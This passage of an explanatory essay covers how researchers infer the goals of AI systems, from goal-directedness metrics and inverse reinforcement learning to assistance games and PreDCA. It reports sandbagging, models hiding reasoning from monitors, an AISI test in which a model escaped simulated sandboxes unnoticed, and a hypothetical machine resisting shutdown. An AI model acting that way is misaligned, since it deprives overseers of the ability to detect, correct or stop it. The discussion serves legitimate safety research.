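A low score can also mean that the model has a goal but lacks the ability to achieve it. Suppose someone asks a model to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, and it picks the wrong pair. A model that wasn't trying and chose at random would be wrong two times out of three. One that was trying and could measure blocks accurately might be wrong 5% of the time. With equal priors, the failure lowers the probability that this model was trying from 0.5 to 0.07. But if the model measures so badly that it would be wrong 60% of the time even when trying, the same failure lowers the probability only to 0.47.

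Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build this condition into their measure:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its capabilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The possible two-block towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm, so random choices average 16 cm. Two models both average 17 cm. The first measures well enough that it could average 18 cm, so it scores 0.5. The second couldn't average more than 17 cm, so it scores 1.

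Everitt and colleagues tested a model on the parts of the task separately to find out what it could do. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, using measurements that had errors of about 10% and could be repeated any number of times. They then simulated how tall the model's towers would be if it measured that carefully every time.

A study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information, though the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close enough that it was unclear whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take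 several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did worse than it could have.

Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only the models' pursuit of the goal in the instructions, and that developers may also have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might therefore be pursuing brevity effectively rather than being lazy. Its low score is evidence that it wasn't aiming only to build a tall tower, but doesn't show that it lacks goals.

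The method also relies on the model doing its best on the separate parts. If it deliberately did badly on those too, which researchers call *sandbagging*, it would look like the second model in the example, which had poor ability and a perfect score for effort. In December 2025, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published the results of an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors couldn't identify the sandbagging models when they had access only to inputs and outputs.

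### A blurred map of the maze

Sometimes a model fails because it represents its situation incorrectly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model had to navigate fully visible mazes written as text. It made more wrong moves in larger and more complicated mazes, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze or swapped its start and finish.

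Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict what was in each square of the maze from the model's internal activity. It got about 70% of squares right and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, but it was less accurate on walls. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. They attribute these mistakes to the model's imprecise representation of the maze, not to a failure to pursue the goal.

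This is a sensible way to use internal evidence, but 58% probably overstates how much the map explains. There are only four possible moves, and in an open maze two of them are often equally good, so some of the model's mistakes would be correct moves on an inaccurate map just by chance. The model's moves also usually fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one. And altering the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so the researchers had to alter every layer at once. As with the brightness transistors, the model may not use the information in the form that the researchers found.

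### Recovering the reward used in training

Many language models were trained with a reward function that researchers can try to recover. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, fit a reward function to the judgements, and train the model to score well on it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the trained model's answers as an expert's demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them, using a margin between better and worse behaviour as Ng and Russell did. The paper reports that the recovered reward functions agree closely with human judgements.

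That could help developers understand what their training encouraged. It is weaker evidence of what the model is trying to do, because a model can earn a high reward for the wrong reasons, as in reward hacking. Agreement with human judgements doesn't establish the model's goal either, since a model whose goal was only to *seem* helpful would give many of the same answers as one whose goal was to be helpful.

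*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests another standard of comparison for learned reward functions. They could be tested using psychologists' mathematical models of how people infer goals from actions and remarks, under different assumptions about how the speaker thinks. The results would still depend on those assumptions, as they did for the dieter.

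### What past behaviour can rule out

An auditor usually wants to know what a model will do in situations nobody has tested. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this can be impossible to predict even for an observer who knows the AI's goal. The paper assumes that the AI always chooses what it expects to serve that goal best, and that it has learned exactly what its actions lead to where it was trained. But what it expects its actions to lead to elsewhere depends on its *world model*, its beliefs about what causes what, which the observer doesn't know.

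In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, A works for half and B works for everyone. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. The AI has all this information, and its goal is to make as many patients well as possible.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure good. Nothing changes for the first 40%, so A still helps half of them (20% of all patients) and B helps all of them (40%). But the AI has never seen the other 60% with good blood pressure. It might believe that B would now help all of them and A none, which would put B ahead by 80 percentage points overall, or it might believe the reverse, which would put A ahead by 40. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

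Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a choice out. In this simple case, the AI certainly won't choose A if

$$P(\text{good pressure and B works}) - P(\text{good pressure and A works}) > 1 - P(\text{good pressure})$$

The left side is B's known advantage, and the right side is the share of patients whose response is unknown. Here 0.2 is less than 0.6, so the observer can't rule anything out. With the same success rates, B would be certain if more than two thirds of patients already had good blood pressure.

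Seeing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities, as it did with the parrot. But if the AI knows that something affecting blood pressure has changed and doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much past behaviour they have seen. Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder still. If the observer knows only that the AI would also count as healthy at least 90% of the patients the observer calls healthy, the largest lead the AI might give A grows from 40 points to 64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the one they measured, every choice remains possible.

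Some questions about an AI's motives cannot be answered from its behaviour. On one definition, a decision about a person is fair if they would have fared equally well had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI meant to be unfair.

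These are limits on what anyone can *guarantee*, since a guarantee has to hold under a bizarre theory of blood pressure as well as a sensible one. A doctor who thought the bizarre theory improbable could still make a good guess about the AI's choice, but the guess would depend partly on the doctor's prior about how such an AI thinks. That may be good enough for ordinary purposes, but it is less reassuring when the aim is to rule out a dangerous choice.

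### Actions that suit almost any goal

Some actions are useful whatever an agent wants. Computer scientists call these *convergent instrumental subgoals*, and examples from Everitt and colleagues include acquiring resources and seeking power. Such actions can be alarming, but they are little help in identifying the agent's goal.

Suppose an AI agent at a company gets itself more computing time. Its goal might be to design a drug, win a chess tournament, or copy the company's secrets for a rival. If it would seek more computing time with probability 0.9 under each of these goals, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, and the three goals remain as probable relative to one another as before. But if an agent with no particular goal would do this with probability 0.1, the action multiplies the odds that the agent has a goal by nine.

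The same problem affects good behaviour. If a model can tell that someone is testing it, and expects its developers to retrain it if it misbehaves, behaving well is useful for almost any goal it might have. Arghal and colleagues give this as one reason why observing a model's behaviour can't guarantee that it has the intended goals. A good test result is still strong evidence if the model can't recognise the test or can't plan around it.

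MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, its score for the step is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A model that raises money for a hospital through a single bank account will therefore score at least as high for filling the account as for funding the hospital. To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter has to break the link, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse and the ice, and see whether the model still tries to raise money when none of it can reach the hospital. The same result can help reveal longer-term goals early, since an agent with plans for next week should show some sign of them tomorrow.

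An action is better evidence of an agent's goal when few goals would explain it. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some of their mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key, as it would have for any destination behind the door. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

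Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with its instructions. The model's behavior doesn't establish that it wants keys, but its response to the useless key revealed something about it that its response to the useful key couldn't.

### How far written reasoning helps

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which can settle questions that their actions leave open. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about taking more measurements means that it had probably thought of doing so. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that most leading models are "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", meaning that a monitor can often catch them misbehaving. It also reports that longer written reasoning generally makes misbehavior easier to catch.

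In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), AISI concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from AISI's pre-release tests of models.

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it, because the steps that matter then have to appear in the text. A Chinese news report on AISI's study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes models quickly becoming able to do harder tasks without it. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content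 out of their reasoning when told to, although they find it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

Like the dieter's remark to her friends, a model's account of its reasons is therefore useful evidence as long as one has grounds to think it sincere. Without it, misbehavior can be harder to detect. In another of AISI's tests, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all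 the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a plan with many visible steps is still hard to hide.

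## Machines designed to infer what they are for

Some researchers want to build machines that start out unsure of their purpose and infer it from the people around them. Such a machine would have much the same task as an archaeologist trying to work out what the Antikythera mechanism was for, except that the machine's makers are still alive and its conclusion will affect them.

### A reward function as evidence

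Engineers often tell a robot what to do by writing a reward function, and they often leave something out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants.

Alice is designing a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, and she writes a reward function that works well on maps with those terrains. Later the robot encounters lava. The reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that took the function literally might drive into it.

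A robot that knows which maps Alice had in mind can do better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would really value in the environment she was thinking of:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta \times \text{true value of the resulting behaviour in training}}$$

This is noisy rationality again, with the writing of a reward function as the action. β measures how good the designer is at it. In symbols, $\tilde w$ is the list of weights Alice wrote, $\tilde M$ is the training environment, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature counts of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces there. Bayes' rule gives the probability that her true weights are *w*:

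$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. People make a similar inference in conversation. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all."

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training map has two equally long routes, one over dirt and one over three squares of grass. Alice can write either "each grass square costs 1", which makes the robot take the dirt route, or "each grass square earns 1", which makes it take the grass. She writes the first. If grass really costs her 1 a square, the dirt route is worth 0 to her and the grass route −3, so with β = 1 the probability that she writes this is

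$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

If she valued grass at +1 a square, the probability would be 0.05. A robot with equal priors therefore assigns a 95% probability to her wanting it to avoid grass.

Suppose a square of lava is worth either −10 or +10 to her, with a prior probability of 1/2 for each. Neither training route crosses lava, so what she wrote is equally probable either way. The robot has learned about grass, but it still assigns a probability of 1/2 to each value for lava.

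Uncertainty about lava's value isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. The average of the possible values is zero, so a robot that maximised average reward would treat lava as harmless, just as a robot that takes its reward function literally does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among the reward functions it considers plausible, so it treats lava as worth −10 and goes around it. They acknowledge that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason, and expect that asking the designer will eventually work better.

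In the simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred Alice's true reward avoided the lava better than robots that took her reward function literally. They also did better in a test with two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the new maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other, and the robots that inferred her true reward headed for a target that both sensors detected.

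In a harder version, the robot had no "lava" feature. For each square, it received 50 numbers that varied with the terrain. When the written reward depended directly on these numbers, the results were about as good as before. When it depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier could easily mistake some of the lava for the target.

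No real designer wrote a reward function for these tests, and in the simpler ones the researchers chose it at random, so it is still unknown how well the method copes with the mistakes people actually make. The robot also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would represent what Alice wants.

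### Serving a reward the machine doesn't know

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot act together. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function, and the robot starts with a prior over it. The robot's purpose is therefore to serve this person, though it begins uncertain about what that involves.

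Serving a person's desires is different from sharing them. A robot that watches someone in the morning may well infer that the person wants coffee. The robot should then want the person to have coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, "we don't want the robot to want coffee".

The game also changes how the person ought to behave. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would alone, but a person teaching a robot may do better by being slightly inefficient. In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

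Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects her to act efficiently will infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will infer that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

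Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated people teaching a robot to find its way around a grid, using 500 random sets of rewards. In one case, the efficient demonstration was to go to the best area and stay there, while the instructive one was to visit both good areas. Robots that learned from instructive demonstrations did better afterwards.

The simulated teachers knew how the robot would learn, which real people usually don't. If a person was just doing her work and the robot assumed she was teaching it, the robot would interpret two staples as a sign that θ was below 0.45, when it might be 0.49.

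### Specifying the inference in advance

In this game, somebody has already told the robot which person to serve. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way for a very capable machine to find that person by itself. She first called it Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA) and later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) explains.

The machine considers hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself and its user. Under each hypothesis, it works out which programs are running, counting a human mind as a program, and which of those are agents. It then looks for *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented the machine from existing. These include the person who switched it on and that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. The machine has to narrow the precursors down to the people it should serve, infer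 their goals, and pursue some combination of those goals.

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, builds on PreDCA but is less rigorous and closer to existing systems. One part of the machine learns a predictive model of the world. Other programs find a chosen person, the operator, in that model and infer the operator's goal from what the model predicts they would do. A search program then looks for actions that serve the goal.

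Both proposals judge a possible goal in roughly this way:

$$P(\text{goal}) \propto \frac{2^{-\text{length of the goal's shortest description in bits}}}{\text{share of random policies that serve the goal at least as well}}$$

A goal does well if it is simple and if few random policies would serve it as well as the person's own behaviour does.

Suppose a woman walks to the post office on three mornings. Each walk has ten junctions with two turnings each, so there are 1,024 possible routes, and 8 of them, or 1 in 128, lead to the post office. If the goal "reach the post office every morning" takes 12 bits to describe, it scores 2<sup>−12</sup> × 128<sup>3</sup>, or 512. The goal "make exactly these 30 turns" takes 30 bits for the list and perhaps 5 for the rest. Only one of the 2<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of turns achieves it, so it scores 2<sup>−35</sup> × 2<sup>30</sup>, or 1/32. The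 post office goal therefore scores about 16,000 times higher.

With more evidence, a rival goal of this kind could catch up. Some program of fixed length, perhaps a million bits, would reproduce all her decisions, and the goal "do whatever this program does" is barely longer. Each further morning multiplies that goal's score by 1,024 but the post office's by only 128, so the scores would be equal after about 333,000 mornings. Nobody makes that many trips to the post office, but a policy also covers what she would do in situations that never arise, and there are far more of those. Drawing the random policies in a way that favours short programs would stop the rival from overtaking the post office, but it would also shrink the post office's lead, because walking there every day is a simple policy too.

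Somebody has to make that choice before the machine sees any evidence, along with several others:

- Which part of the world is the user? PreDCA looks for a human precursor whose actions affect the machine very directly, such as somebody in the same room. *Finding Goals in the World Model* relies on a program that recognises the operator, but leaves the design of that program to later research.
- At what time? PreDCA uses the user's goals from before the machine existed, so that the machine can't make its job easier by changing what the user wants. *Finding Goals in the World Model* sets no such date.
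- What counts as an agent? In both, it is a program that serves some simple goal much better than random policies would. Chess programs, thermometers and even evolution might pass this test more easily than people do.
- Which prior? Both favour goals with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language. If the machine represents the world very differently from people, strange goals may look simple to it.
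- How rational is the user? Both assume that people are good at getting what they want. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests that a goal should become less probable again if the person seems to pursue it too well, because people aren't perfect.

The last assumption rules out a planner that wants the opposite of everything it does. Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's view that behaviour alone can't reveal goals, but her formula relies on what look like normative assumptions.

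Even PreDCA's test for whether a program is running may be wrong. A program passes if the world would look different had the program's output been different. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* objects that this finds programs whose outputs the world contains information about, whether or not they are running. For example, a shop's till adds up a bill, and a program that nobody has ever run would get the same total by a different method. If that program's answer were different, arithmetic would be different, and so would the receipt, so the program passes the test without ever having run. The critique also says that the mathematics can only give positive value to running a program, so it can't represent a wish that some program should not run.

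Kosoy favors this approach because a proof lets researchers concentrate on whether its assumptions are true, instead of relying on a series of plausible steps, any of which might hide a mistake. She compares it to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password. She thinks the research is going well, but that most of it is still to be done.

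### When the machine is sure of the wrong answer

A machine that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to let that person stop it. Suppose a robot is about to throw out a box of old letters. It estimates a 90% chance that throwing them out is worth 10 to their owner and a 10% chance that it is worth −40. Throwing them out without asking is worth 5 on average. Asking first is worth 9, because the owner will say no if she wants the letters. But asking becomes less useful as the robot grows more certain that she doesn't want them. At 99.9%, asking adds only 0.04, and the harm from a short delay could easily outweigh that gain.

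Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, doubts that a machine's uncertainty about its goal is much of a safeguard. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that thinks three goals are possible. It is pursuing the first when it sees people approaching its off switch. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and the other two are equally likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine would score 10 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. A compromise would score 4 either way, and people would score 6 without the machine. Shutting down is then better than guessing or compromising. But the machine could score 10 by staying on, watching people until it knew which goal was right, and then pursuing it, so it resists being switched off.

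If the right goal is on the machine's list, this may turn out well. If it isn't, the machine will still settle on one of the listed goals, as the observer of the window blind did when glare wasn't on the list. People will have trouble correcting the machine, because it takes their protests as evidence about which of its listed goals is right. It also has a reason to stop them changing the list, since a machine with a different list would pursue something else. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It would presumably let people correct its choice of colour, but not its plan to make paperclips.

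A wrong assumption about how rational people are can be just as hard to correct. If a machine assumes that people always do what they want, it will become more confident with every doughnut a dieter buys that she wants them, whatever she tells it.

Defenders of the approach reply that the fault lies with the prior and that uncertainty itself is still useful. They would give some probability to every goal that a program could express, so that the right one is always included. The machine would then resist being switched off only if it expected the shutdown to be bad for people, and a very capable machine would usually be right about that. Another reply is that the prior only has to be good enough for current machines, and cognitive science may improve it as the machines improve.

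The first reply is right about where the problem starts, but including the right goal isn't enough, because the machine also needs the right account of how goals lead to behaviour. A wrong account can fit everything people do. A more intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily discover the error, because it would use the same assumptions to judge what counts as an error. The second reply seems more promising, but it depends on people being able to replace the prior when they find a better one, and the machine may have reason to stop them.

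### Priors learned from text

Language models may already have a usable prior, because they have learned from an enormous amount of text in which people talk about what they want. If so, perhaps nobody needs to write one by hand.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use a language model in this way. Their program keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary words, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles". When the user says something, the program has the model role-play a person with each goal and calculates how probable the remark would be. It uses these probabilities as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. If the user asks for something sweet, cocoa becomes more probable than noodles.

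The list also contains an "unspecified" goal, for which the model role-plays a person without being told what that person wants. Suppose the user asks for something refreshing, and the model gives this remark a probability of 0.001 from someone who wants cocoa, 0.0005 from someone who wants noodles, and 0.004 from a person in general. With equal priors, the unspecified goal has a probability of 0.73. Since this is the most probable goal, the program prompts the model to suggest new ones. A language model can roughly estimate how likely people in general are to say something, so it can give a likelihood for "something else", which the observer of the window blind couldn't do.

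Ma and colleagues report that the method could follow a wide range of goals in simulated grocery shopping and household tasks. However, the simulated user was also a language model, and real shoppers may be harder to understand.

Several recent tests measure whether AI systems can infer what people leave unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment but may still want calls from emergency contacts. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a model receives a person's planning files and a plan for a robot, and has to name the goals the person had in mind but left out of the robot's instructions. *UUBench* (2026) uses 216 video clips in which speakers don't fully state their intentions. A lowered gaze may suggest that someone wants reassurance, but a system also has to consider their words and the situation to tell.

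*AURA* (2026) measures how much it helps an assistant to infer the user's intention in a separate step. Its 100 test questions don't directly state what the user needs to know. For example, someone may ask where a colleague is when they want to know whether the colleague is free. Answering the literal question scored 0.223 out of 1 for meeting the unstated need. An assistant that could reason and look things up scored 0.733, and adding the inference step raised this to 0.804.

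Most of the improvement therefore came without that step. The step's benefit also depended on giving the system worked examples. In a further comparison, the step added 0.163 with examples unrelated to the test questions but only 0.035 without any examples, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

*Robobench* (2025) finds that models interpreting instructions for robots do worse when they have to infer the object and the aim from context than when the instructions state them. In the paper's test on 100 episodes, prompting GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to bring out the hidden intention before answering left this gap essentially unchanged, though stronger models have come out since.

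Together, the tests suggest that general knowledge about people can partly replace Kosoy's mathematical prior, at least for inferring everyday wishes. She would fairly object that without a theory, nobody can be confident that such results will carry over to new situations and more capable systems. A model may guess correctly about emergency contacts because people have written about similar cases, but it has no first-hand accounts of living with a machine much more intelligent than humans.

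### Knowing a purpose and adopting it

Knowing what someone wants also doesn't make a machine want to help. A swindler may understand perfectly what a widower wants and use that knowledge to cheat him. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, an online post, calls learning people's goals the "easy step", because even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn them for its own ends.

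"Easy" is too strong if the evidence can't establish what the dieter wants. But the distinction still matters for the tests, because a model with a perfect score on *AURA* would have shown only that it can discover people's hidden needs. It might still ignore or exploit those needs when doing so served another goal.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot serves the person by definition. *Finding Goals in the World Model* connects the inferred goal directly to the program that chooses actions, though it warns that other parts of the machine might develop goals of their own as they learn. A language model's willingness to help comes from its training. Auditors test whether that training has worked, but their methods often fail when a model conceals its goal.

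### Robots that start with a stated purpose

In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) leave less for the machine to infer. They discuss robots that learn by exploring whatever is new or surprising. Such a robot may spend its time on useless things, or look through somebody's bag.

In Baldassarre and colleagues' framework, a person has a purpose for the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot holds its own version of this purpose, called a *desire*, and finds out which goals satisfy it in each place. The goal might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

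The robot's desire may still differ from the person's purpose. Suppose the person wants each kind of fruit in its own container, but the robot has learned to sort by colour. Nobody would notice the difference if the fruit were yellow bananas and red apples, but the robot would split red and green apples between two containers. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the *purpose-desire alignment problem*. They treat finding suitable goals in a new kitchen and deciding what to do when the battery runs low during sorting as two further problems.

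Designers can build some desires into a robot, such as keeping its battery charged. The robot can also learn a desire from its user, but only if it has a built-in drive or learning mechanism that leads it to find out what the user wants. Even if the user can state a purpose in one sentence, a designer still has to decide beforehand how the robot will interpret it.
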